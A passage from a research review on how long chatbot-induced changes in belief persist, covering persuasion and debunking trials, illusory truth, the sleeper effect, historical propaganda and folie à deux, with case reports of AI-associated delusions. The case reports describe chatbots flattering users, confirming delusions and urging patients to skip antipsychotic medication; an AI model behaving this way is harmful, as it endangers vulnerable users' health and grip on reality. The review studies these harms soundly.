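The tutored group seem to have kept 88% of the change when compared only with their own starting point. Compared with the control group and adjusted for starting beliefs, the tutor's effect was 36.6 points right after the chat, 29.1 after ten days and 20.0 after two months, so 55% of it remained. About two-thirds of the decline came from the control group, whose belief in the myth fell by 10 points although nobody had corrected them. The other third came from tutored people going back to the myth.

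The control group's belief may have fallen because each person was re-rating the myth she had rated highest, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the next time. Repeated questions about a myth might also prompt someone to look it up. Either process would probably have lowered belief in the tutored group even without tutoring, so 55% is the fairer figure. It is somewhat uncertain because 20% of the control group and 11% of the tutored group had dropped out by two months.

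In Corbett and Tangen's study, the difference between the tutor and the textbook was 9.8 points straight after, 12.2 after ten days and 8.1 after two months. They describe the two as converging by two months because the margin of error then just included zero, but the difference itself had hardly shrunk. The result leaves open whether a conversation has a lasting advantage over a good written explanation.

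Corrections of new conspiracy theories have produced less clear results. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied people who suspected a conspiracy in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued against the conspiracy theory, discussed an unrelated subject with a chatbot, or read a list of known facts. Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death.

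The later surveys did not measure whether these corrections lasted. About a month after the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 872 of its 1,042 believers about a more recent event, a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan, and about popular conspiracy theories in general. They were testing whether scepticism about one theory carries over to others, which is a more demanding test than whether a correction lasts.

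The people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were no less suspicious about the church attack than the others (the 0.5-point difference could easily be due to chance). Their belief in popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but that difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who had tended to drop out. In the Trump experiment, there was a second attempt on Trump's life two months later. Believers who had received the debunking had about half the odds, compared with other believers, of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt. But only 270 believers answered the later survey, 138 of whom had received the debunking.

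Costello and colleagues also used the persistence coefficient to estimate that 12% of a person's change of mind about Kirk's death showed up in their beliefs about the church attack, and 19% in their beliefs about other conspiracy theories. They say that this is not a causal effect and call it suggestive. The percentages did not differ reliably between people who had talked to the debunking chatbot and those in the control groups. The researchers expected this because they think any change of mind should partly persist, whatever caused it.

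Random variation in people's answers would produce the same pattern. Someone whose second answer is lower than her first is probably a little less suspicious than her first answer suggested, and her views of other events would reflect that too. The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem, and it showed no difference for the church attack.

### Feelings and moral judgements

Some conversations are meant to change how people feel about others. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 1,104 Democrats to rate their warmth towards Republicans from 0 to 100. About half then spent five minutes asking about environmental policy to a chatbot that played a typical Republican, while the others debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. The first group ended up 9.8 points warmer towards Republicans than the second.

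A week later the difference was 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. Many participants had given ratings at or near zero, which makes averages a poor summary, so the researchers also ranked everyone from coldest to warmest and compared the ranks. On that measure, about 21% of the effect remained, which was statistically distinguishable from zero. When they added people from an earlier experiment with ten-minute chats, the remaining effect was about an eighth of a standard deviation, also distinguishable from zero. On both measures, most of the effect had gone within seven days.

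The remaining effect may vary from person to person. In the combined data, it was about a quarter of a standard deviation among the more extreme half of the Democrats, twice the overall figure. But Lira Luttges and colleagues had planned to test whether extremity changed the result in the larger experiment, and that test was inconclusive.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study from Hong Kong, is at the other end of the range. Its 53 participants used a 9-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each of eight scenarios, they spoke with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of these conversations, the chatbot tried to change their rating, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the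 other four, it made small talk.

Forty-seven people rated the scenarios again about two weeks later, and the shift towards leniency had lasted without growing. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 before the chat to 6.98 straight after it and 6.81 at follow-up. Teng and colleagues describe this as the effect growing stronger, but ratings of the small-talk scenarios had also drifted down by then, from 5.58 to 5.38. Subtracting that drift leaves an effect of 0.47 points at both times. The shift towards strictness grew from about 1.3 points to 1.5, but it came from only 26 people, and the difference between the two later ratings was well within chance.

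The design also makes it easy to overestimate persistence. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but such ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people give them again. The small-talk scenarios are an imperfect check on this, because they mixed high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Even so, a study of 47 people can't outweigh much larger ones in which most of the effect faded. In the smaller study, the effect on a related judgement of how severely the offender deserved punishment was no longer detectable overall after two weeks.

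Teng and colleagues suggest that AI influence may last longer than ordinary social influence, since earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions lasts no more than three days. But this compares a five-minute argument with conformity, which is a different kind of influence. The policy study is a much better test, because people and AI models argued about the same issues and the researchers followed up on both. They could not tell whether the two effects faded at different rates.

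### Does debunking last longer than persuasion?

At first sight, corrections of myths last longer than changes in policy views. The AI tutor kept 55% of its effect after two months, while policy conversations kept about 40% of theirs after one month. One possible reason is that what people later hear about a myth mostly supports the correction. Someone who has learned that people use their whole brain is unlikely to come across good evidence that they use only 10% of it, but someone persuaded by a chatbot to support a tax will probably soon hear arguments against it.

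The tutor experiment supports this explanation only in part. Belief in the control group drifted towards the truth, as expected if the surrounding information was good, but belief in the tutored group rose by about 5 points. The explanation fits conspiracy theories even less well. Believers often return to the friends and websites that supplied the theory, so corrections should fade quickly, but the 2024 effect was still there after two months.

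Changes to factual beliefs may also last longer than changes to preferences. Learning that brain scans show activity throughout the brain removes the basis for the 10% myth. A view about immigration or taxation depends on weighing many considerations, and a conversation may change it by bringing a few of them to the front of a person's mind. When the person stops thinking about those, the old view returns, even though nobody has refuted the points made in the conversation. The rapid loss of warmth towards Republicans fits this account, because people had only a few minutes of pleasant surprise to weigh against years of dislike. The moral judgements don't fit it, but they come from the smallest study.

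The difference may also come from how researchers measured the effects. The debunking studies recruited people who already held the false belief, often strongly, so their belief had a lot of room to weaken. When the first effect is large, what remains of it is easy to detect. If a fifth of the tutor's effect had lasted, that would still be 7 points, but a fifth of the shift among voters would be less than one point, too small to distinguish from random differences between groups. A reader who counts which effects were "still significant" will therefore tend to conclude that debunking lasts, even if all the effects fade at the same rate.

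The delays also differ, and none of these experiments followed a debunking for ten months. If the tutor's effect kept shrinking by 45% every two months, 5% would be left after ten, less than the 14% in the policy study. Fading probably slows down, so this is not a forecast, but the figures are compatible with either kind of change lasting longer. To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign people to conversations of equal length about either a factual claim or a policy, then question both groups on the same dates.

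Nobody has used a chatbot to convince people of a plain falsehood, left them uncorrected and measured their beliefs months later, and doing so would be hard to justify. When Costello's team had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories, they corrected participants in the same session. The evidence on whether changes in factual beliefs last is therefore about changes towards the truth.

The policy conversations come closest to filling the gap, because some of the persuaders' claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong. Some of the 1.9 points that lasted may therefore come from false claims that participants did not recognise as false, but the follow-up measured opinions about policies, not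 belief in the individual claims.

All of these exposures were short. In the study with the longest conversations, a typical one lasted 14 minutes, less than a thousandth of the 300 hours that Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT. The retention shares measure how much remains of a small change of mind that a person has no particular reason to maintain. They can't be multiplied by conversation length to estimate the effect on Brooks, because he returned to the subject every day and left no gap in which the effect could fade.

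## Do longer exposure and a person's own effort make a belief last?

Allan Brooks talked to a chatbot for longer than the people in these trials did, and more of the theory he believed was his own. Either difference could make a belief harder to lose. Psychologists have studied four processes that might have this effect: thinking hard about an argument, producing arguments oneself, hearing a claim again, and forgetting where it came from. In most of their experiments, they exposed people to the material for a few minutes and followed them for a few weeks at most. Evidence about exposures of months or years comes mainly from studies of television, schools and governments.

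### Thinking hard about an argument

Psychologists use the term elaboration for thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. According to Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration-likelihood model, people who are able and motivated to elaborate respond to the quality of the arguments, while others rely on simpler cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. The model predicts that opinions formed through elaboration will last longer than those based on such cues.

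Haugtvedt and Petty tested this in 1992 with students who differed in how much they enjoyed thinking. The students saw an advertisement for a telephone answering machine, and both groups liked the product about equally straight afterwards. Two days later, those who enjoyed thinking more had kept more of their favourable opinion. In a second experiment, such students also held on better to a new belief, that a food additive was unsafe, after reading the opposing case. The researchers could not assign people to enjoy thinking, so another trait might explain the results, and the first experiment followed opinions for only two days.

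If elaboration is what makes a belief last, hours spent with a chatbot are a poor guide to how long its influence will persist, because one user may question every reply while another skims hundreds without thinking them through. Careful thought can also weaken the chatbot's influence, since a person who examines a weak argument is more likely to reject it. The beliefs most likely to last would be those whose arguments still seem good after the user has examined them. A chatbot that answers each doubt as it comes up can keep even a poor theory convincing under that examination for a long time.

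### Arguing oneself into a belief

In 1967 William Watts compared students who read a persuasive message with students who wrote their own arguments for the same position. The two groups changed their minds by about the same amount at first. Six weeks later, the writers had kept their new opinions better than the readers had. The writers also reported discussing and reading about the subject more in the meantime.

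Watts's result has two possible explanations. People may remember their own arguments better and find them more convincing, since they choose ones that fit what they already think. Or writing may have interested the students enough that they went on persuading themselves after they left. In that case, effort made the opinion last by prolonging the exposure, and less than six weeks had passed between the end of the persuasion and the six-week follow-up. Nobody told these students that they had been misled, so the experiment tested whether the opinion survived withdrawal, while the firefighter experiments, in which writing an explanation helped a belief survive a debriefing, tested disclosure.

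Acting on a belief may have a similar effect. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people dislike noticing a conflict between their actions and their beliefs, and often resolve it by changing their beliefs. Someone who has warned the authorities about a discovery would therefore have a reason to keep believing in it. In the best-known test of the theory, students write an essay against their own view. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues repeated this test in dozens of laboratories. Writing the essay moved students towards the position they had defended. The theory predicts a larger shift when researchers stress that students are free to refuse, but this made no clear difference. Writing therefore seems to change minds, but the reason is less certain than textbooks suggest.

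When a chatbot develops a user's ideas, as ChatGPT did with Brooks's, it is hard to say who is producing the arguments. If self-persuasion depends on the effort of producing arguments, leaving that effort to a chatbot should weaken it. But if it depends on regarding an argument as one's own, a chatbot that puts a user's idea into better words might strengthen it. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by having some people write arguments, others edit a chatbot's arguments and others only read them, then measuring everyone's beliefs six weeks later.

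### Hearing it again

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even without new evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for signs of selective publication.

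The effect of one earlier reading fades quickly. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, showed people trivia statements that few would know to be true or false and had them sort the statements by topic. Participants later rated the truth of some of these statements, along with new ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers analysed answers from 567 people.

| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference | Share of the immediate difference |
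|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 100% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 57% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 40% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 21% |

Most of the loss came in the first day, and what remained shrank more slowly. Ye and colleagues compared studies with different delays and found no such steady decline, but those studies also differed in their materials and tasks. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at every delay, so their result is better evidence about fading.

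A chatbot user may meet the same idea hundreds of times. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second reading raised belief the most, with each later one adding less, so hundreds of repetitions would probably not have hundreds of times the effect of one. They might still slow the fading, since each new conversation refreshes the familiarity, but neither experiment tested that. A chatbot rarely repeats itself word for word, but this seems to matter little, since Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between exact repetition and repetition of the gist.

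What people do when they first meet a claim matters more. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.47 standard deviations among people who had only read or heard the statements, but by 0.10 among those who had judged whether each one was true. Earlier experiments suggest that the protection from judging wears off after about two days. When there were clear signs that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable speaker, people on average rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

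These experiments mostly use statements that people have no opinion about. Repetition has less reliable effects on very implausible claims, so it seems unlikely to establish a belief like Brooks's on its own. But it could make a theory that a user already finds plausible feel like established knowledge.

### Forgetting where it came from

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had a greater effect on their opinions after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. They first proposed that people reject a message from a source they distrust, then forget the source and remember the message. But in later experiments, people could often still name the source when asked. Hovland and Walter Weiss therefore proposed that people gradually stop associating the message with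 its source, so they no longer think of the source when they think about the subject.

Researchers found the sleeper effect hard to reproduce, and some concluded that it did not exist. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results from people who had received a message along with a reason to distrust it, such as an unqualified author or a note calling the conclusion false. The first follow-up came 18 days later on average. Over that time, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who had reason to trust the source. Among those with reason to distrust it, agreement rose by 0.08, but it rose just as much among people who had received no message. On average, then, the influence of a distrusted message held steady while that of a trusted message faded.

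A real increase of about 0.25 standard deviations appeared only when people learned the reason for distrust after the message and had been willing and able to think about it, for instance because it mattered to them, they knew the subject or they had seen the message more than once. The increase was larger when the reason for distrust had at first cancelled the message's effect. When a message persuaded people despite the warning, its influence faded as usual.

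*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) proposed an explanation for why the order of a message and a warning matters. In this account, the two pull in opposite directions and fade at different speeds, and whichever comes first lasts longer. When the warning comes second, it fades faster than the message, so agreement rises although the person has heard nothing new. The same could happen with a corrected conspiracy belief.

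An experiment by David Mazursky and Yaacov Schul, which Kumkale and Albarracín describe, links the sleeper effect to elaboration. People read about a new car and later saw a disclaimer. Some first had to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments. Their agreement rose by 0.59 standard deviations over time, while agreement among the others fell by 0.26. The samples were small and the margins of error wide, but the pattern fits the wider results, which show that a message keeps more of its influence after the warning has lost its effect if people have thought more about the message.

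A warning at the end of a long, absorbing conversation with a chatbot meets both conditions, because the user has thought about the subject at length and learns only afterwards that the chatbot was unreliable. But a sleeper effect also requires the warning to work at first. The debriefing about the biased writing assistant had no detectable effect on attitudes, so a sleeper effect there is unlikely. The conspiracy corrections cancelled the earlier persuasion, but they also supplied counter-arguments, which people may remember as well as they remember the claims. A user is most at risk of returning to her theory if she drops it at once solely because she hears that her chatbot flatters people, and never hears why the theory is wrong.

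Reminding people that a claim came from a source they distrust might help them resist it. Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland reminded some people of the distrusted source just before asking for their opinions again. Between the two measurements, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations in that group and rose by 0.11 in the group without a reminder, although neither change was clearly different from zero.

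### When the AI is switched off

Several experiments have tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had volunteers diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. The more numerous colour decided the diagnosis. A simulated AI gave good advice on every kind of sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always got wrong. After 60 samples, the researchers switched off the AI and the volunteers classified 25 more.

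The same researchers repeated the procedure in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) and had some people first read that AI systems can make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | With the AI on | After it was off | Share of extra errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, AI advice | 35% | 18% | 45% |
| 2023, never had advice | 6% | 5% | |
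| 2026, AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% | 58% |
| 2026, AI advice, warning | 32% | 15% | 32% |
| 2026, never had advice | 4% | 6% | |

The last column compares each group's errors with those of people who never had advice. About half of the AI's influence on unwarned people carried over, although most participants said they had noticed it making mistakes. They also tended to apply the AI's error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In another of the 2023 experiments, practicing alone first did not protect people from the AI's influence. Their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37% once the AI began advising them.

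The difference between 15% and 24% in the table could be due to chance, so the benefit of the warning is less certain than it appears. In an earlier experiment in the 2026 series, people who had read a warning made about half as many of these errors after the AI was off as people who had not (roughly 14% against 28%), and their advantage across the whole task was statistically clear.

Vicente and Matute describe the carry-over as a long-term influence, but the unaided phase followed within the same session. The volunteers may have needed time to start examining the samples properly again. The experiments show that an AI's influence can last for minutes after its help ends, and that people can keep making an error even when they have everything they need to spot it.

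Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that an AI's influence on people's judgements grew with exposure. Participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI that called 65% of the sets sad, when the true share was half. The share of sets that participants called sad before seeing the AI's answer rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. There was no such increase when participants saw other people's answers instead. The AI was present until the final trial, so the experiment did not test how long its influence lasts.

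In a longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news pictures and headlines were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed those items with an AI that argued for the right answer, and immediately afterwards judged new items alone. The AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was in recognising fakes.

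Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run, but their data suggest a milder effect. At the start of the week-four session, two weeks after the previous conversation, accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the beginning of the study, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy fell more steeply only when measured just after people had used the AI, when they may have been tired or expecting help. The study had no group that did the same task without an AI, so boredom with the task could explain part of the decline. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that people would learn the skill from repeated corrections. The researchers also repeated some items from the preceding session, which might have shown whether particular corrections lasted, but they left those answers out of the analysis.

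### Trials that last for weeks

Recent randomized trials of daily chatbot use measure preferences, feelings and behaviour more often than beliefs. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would turn to an AI or to a person to discuss personal issues. AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. The second survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it can't show whether the shift outlasted the daily conversations.

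*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has a schedule better suited to that question. People used a companion chatbot or played word games for 21 days, and the researchers invited them to another survey four weeks after the final interview. But the trial was about loneliness, self-esteem and how human the chatbot seemed, and was not designed to change beliefs about any particular claim.

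*Directional AI Advice* (2026), which has the longest follow-up, describes a medical experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot around an outpatient visit, through a link that expired when the visit ended. Three to six months later, those patients visited doctors about as often as others did, but the chatbot's effect on which diagnostic tests they had was still detectable. The doctors' own practice showed no lasting change. A single consultation with the chatbot may have permanently changed what patients asked for, or it may have introduced them to the habit of asking AI, which they continued with other chatbots. In the second case, the patients were still getting AI advice, and the experiment measured continued use. Any long trial will face this problem, because researchers can't stop participants from using other chatbots.

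### Television, schools and governments

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla came closest to running a laboratory experiment on long media exposure. In September 2020 they began paying regular Fox News viewers in the United States $15 an hour to watch the rival network CNN for up to seven hours a week, or up to 30 hours over a month. At the end of the month, these viewers differed from a control group in what they knew and in some of their opinions. For example, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long Covid. When the payments stopped, most went back to their old viewing habits, and the effects had largely faded by a later survey.

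Much longer exposures have had more lasting effects. In the 1930s Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College in Vermont, where mostly liberal teachers taught young women from mostly conservative families. In the 1936 presidential campaign, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with about 15% of third- and fourth-year students. Around 1960, about 60% of the women Newcomb had studied preferred John F. Kennedy to Richard Nixon, roughly twice the share he would have expected from their backgrounds. Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb questioned the women again in 1984 and found them still well to the left of comparable women.

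Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to study Germans who had grown up under Nazism. More than half a century after the regime fell, committed anti-Semites, defined as people who gave extreme answers to a whole set of questions about Jews, were two to three times as common in this group as in the population as a whole. Such answers had long been disreputable in Germany, so people are unlikely to have given them out of politeness, and some may have concealed their views, making the measured effect too small.

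Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans seven and twelve years after reunification in 1990. East Germans were considerably more likely to think that the state should provide for people in need, even after accounting for differences in income. The gap was closing, and the researchers estimated it would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from people changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood.

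The effects of a month of CNN faded while those of years of exposure lasted, but the long exposures differed from the month of CNN in much besides length, so length may not explain the difference.

Age is the clearest example of a factor other than length of exposure. German adults lived through the same twelve years of Nazi propaganda as children did, but the generation that had been at school stood out in later surveys. If only length of exposure mattered, their parents should have been as strongly affected. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who was 18 in 1933 was 81 by the first survey, and few older people were left to question. Children also had lessons and the Hitler Youth, in addition to the radio and newspapers that reached everyone. The East German results suggest that duration does matter, since the difference from West Germans was largest among older people, who had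 spent the most years under communism. However, older people also had the least time to adapt to a new economy and the most reason to want the state's protection.

Newcomb found that Bennington women who stayed liberal tended to have liberal husbands and friends, while those who drifted back had often returned to conservative surroundings. The women had partly chosen this company because of the views they formed at college. Their opinions may therefore have lasted because they led the women to people who shared them, rather than surviving unaided for 50 years. The Fox viewers show the reverse, since their old surroundings were still there.

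Compulsion left a pupil in Nazi Germany or a citizen of East Germany with little safe access to public disagreement, so a belief could go unchallenged for years. It could also lead people to only pretend to agree. If they stopped pretending when the regime fell, its influence would seem to have vanished. Prior beliefs also mattered. Voigtländer and Voth found the largest effects in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, where schools were reinforcing what children might already have heard at home.

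### Months of private conversation

Someone who spends months discussing a theory with a chatbot does not closely resemble any of these groups. She is usually an adult who chose to start the conversations, like a television viewer and unlike a schoolchild under a dictatorship, and she can read opposing views whenever she likes. But she also thinks about the theory, argues for it, hears it repeated and may act on it, whereas a viewer can watch CNN without paying much attention.

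The larger uncertainty is whether a belief lasts without the chatbot's company. A chatbot that agrees with its user is both the source of a belief and a companion who shares it. If she stops using it, she loses both, and the belief might fade, as liberal views did among the Bennington women who went home. But if she has told nobody about the belief, it might persist because nobody around her will dispute it. The historical cases can't settle which would happen, because the beliefs in them were public. Germans after 1945 and after 1990 lived in societies that openly argued about what they had been taught.

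People also choose how long they use a chatbot. Those who talk to one about a single theory for months may have been the most inclined to believe it, or may have had the fewest other people to talk to. Their beliefs might last for those reasons, regardless of how long they talked, so a comparison of heavy and light users can't isolate the effect of the time spent.

A trial could separate the effects of longer exposure and a person's own effort for ordinary beliefs. Researchers might choose a harmless question on which the evidence is mixed, and give everyone the same arguments over the same total time. They would randomly assign people to have the conversations in one day or over eight weeks, and either to write arguments themselves or to read the chatbot's. A control group would discuss something else. Researchers would measure belief one, three and six months after the conversations ended,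 and ask whether people had consulted another chatbot in the meantime. This would show whether spreading out the conversations, or writing the arguments oneself, raises the retention share.

Such a trial would still recruit people who stop when the researchers tell them to. It would provide little evidence about users who lose sleep over a theory and can't leave it alone, and no ethics committee would let researchers produce that state on purpose.

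## What happens to AI-associated delusions when the person stops using the chatbot?

Nobody can study AI-associated delusions by experiment, so the evidence comes from case reports, surveys and interviews. Psychiatrists have long studied a similar problem. In 1877 the French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described people who took on the delusions of someone close to them, and named the condition folie à deux, or "madness of two". The person who has the delusion first is called the primary, and the person who takes it on is called the secondary. The traditional treatment was to separate them, which is roughly what happens when someone stops using a chatbot.

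*Shared Psychotic Disorder* (Sharon, 2018) lists four subtypes of the disorder from a 1942 classification. Psychosis here means losing touch with reality.

| Subtype | How two people come to share the delusion | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Folie imposée | A psychotic person passes it to a mentally sound one | The secondary's delusion disappears |
| Folie communiquée | The secondary takes it on after resisting for a long time | The secondary's delusion remains |
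| Folie simultanée | Two predisposed people develop the same psychosis at once | Not part of the definition |
| Folie induite | A person who is already psychotic adopts new delusions from another | Not part of the definition |

AI-associated delusions should clear once the conversations stop if they behave like folie imposée, but will persist if they behave like folie communiquée, in which the user has made the belief their own. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot has no delusion to pass on. Users often supply the first idea, as Allan Brooks did with his remarks about mathematics, so they are partly the primary, who originates the delusion, as well as the secondary, who adopts it. They can also end the separation at any time by going back to the chatbot.

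### Does separating people work?

In shared psychosis, one person (the "secondary") adopts another person's delusion. Psychiatrists originally thought that separating the two was enough to cure the secondary. Sharon describes a newer view that most secondaries also need antipsychotic medication. The evidence for both views is limited.

Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, reviewed 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005. Among the secondaries, the people who took on someone else's delusion, eight were treated with separation alone, 13 with separation and medication, and 26 with medication alone. (These figures add up to 47, so some people must appear twice.) The review does not report treatment results, including how many of the eight recovered.

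Arnone and colleagues nevertheless conclude that separation is often insufficient, because so many secondaries received medication. That doesn't quite follow, since a doctor may prescribe medication on the first day without waiting to see whether separation works. Their stronger argument is that 12 of the 42 secondaries had another diagnosis, most often schizophrenia, so some would probably have become ill whoever they lived with.

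*Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (2019) reviews the cases of 48 children from 30 families. Of the 45 with the relevant information, 18 initially lived apart from the adults involved, and their symptoms turned out no differently from those of the children who stayed with them. But the authorities may have removed children from the most disturbed homes, which could hide a benefit of separation.

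Menculini, Balducci and colleagues (2020), in *'Come share my world' of 'madness'*, searched for studies of folie à deux and found only nine usable papers among 834 records. They report that treatments had conflicting outcomes. Schopfer and Eshmawey (2022), in *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, describe a mother and daughter who had lived in near-total isolation for ten years and believed that others were persecuting them. Doctors placed them in separate wards and gave both medication and supportive therapy. The mother recovered, but the daughter improved only partly.

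In a 1998 review of cases in identical twins, Shiwach and Sobin reported less favourable results from separation. Shared genes might explain this. *Folie a deux versus genetically driven delusional disorder* (2004) describes a pair of identical twins and a mother and daughter who met the criteria for folie à deux but may instead have had the same inherited illness. Separating such people removes the other person's influence but not the inherited tendency. Some chatbot users may have a similar tendency, which would remain after they stopped using the chatbot.

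### A diagnosis partly defined by its outcome

*Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters* (Shaikh and Lai, 2022) describes 62-year-old twins who both believed that a "magic man" lived in their bodies and made them weak. The hospital put them in separate units. The secondary twin's delusions improved greatly by her second day, while the primary twin's faded gradually on medication. Shaikh and Lai classed the case as folie imposée because the secondary twin's delusions subsided soon after the separation.

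The reasoning becomes circular if anyone then cites the case as evidence that folie imposée clears after separation. Suppose doctors separate ten pairs and six secondaries recover. The doctors label those six cases folie imposée and the other four folie communiquée. Every case labelled folie imposée has then cleared after separation, but that would still be true if only one secondary had recovered. Doctors also can't use the label to predict who will recover, because they can apply it only once they know the outcome. *Folie à deux, symptoms sharing us a relationship modality*, a report on two sisters, similarly gives the younger one's rapid recovery in hospital as a reason to rule out a chronic psychosis.

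The twins' history is better evidence than the label. Relatives said the secondary twin's delusions grew stronger around her sister, and that she denied having any when they were apart. A belief that repeatedly comes and goes with one person's company probably depends on it. Still, she began taking an antipsychotic on her second day in hospital, and people sometimes deny a delusion they still have.

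Research on chatbots could become circular in the same way. If doctors call a delusion "chatbot-induced" because it cleared when the patient stopped using the chatbot, that case can't be used as evidence that chatbot-induced delusions clear when people stop.

### A delusion that eased over three months

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) is the clearest attempt to apply the lessons of folie à deux to a chatbot. The patient, a 19-year-old man, believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks, antipsychotic tablets had helped little, and he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

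The doctors replaced the tablets with long-acting injections so that he no longer had to decide each day whether to take his medication. In four weekly sessions, they explained that chatbots tend to agree with their users and can reinforce unsafe beliefs. He deleted his chat history, turned off the chatbot's memory, used it only for brief supervised tasks and joined a peer group for social anxiety. The team chose not to argue about whether Noah was right.

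Over about three months, he came to hold the delusions less firmly. He also said he was disappointed that the chatbot had misled him about medication, though he could have felt that way and still believed in the mission. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas note that his stability closely followed his injections. Medication may therefore account for most of the improvement, and reducing his chatbot use may have helped mainly because the chatbot was no longer telling him not to take it.

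### A delusion that cleared and came back

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After a long shift without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether he had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT first said that it could not replace him, but as she pressed it through another sleepless night, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

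Doctors treated her with antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant she took for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Her delusions cleared completely, and she went home after seven days. Three months later, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

The delusion returned when she was again using ChatGPT extensively, but her outpatient psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had just lost sleep while travelling by air. Any of these changes could have contributed. She was also using a newer version of ChatGPT, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues report that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement, so the belief about her brother could evidently return without a chatbot reinforcing it. She recovered within three days of being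 readmitted to hospital and restarting an antipsychotic, and planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

### Recoveries with less medication

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who recovered despite refusing medication towards the end. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT, which told him that his brain was "finally unboxed". In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, partly on the chatbot's advice.

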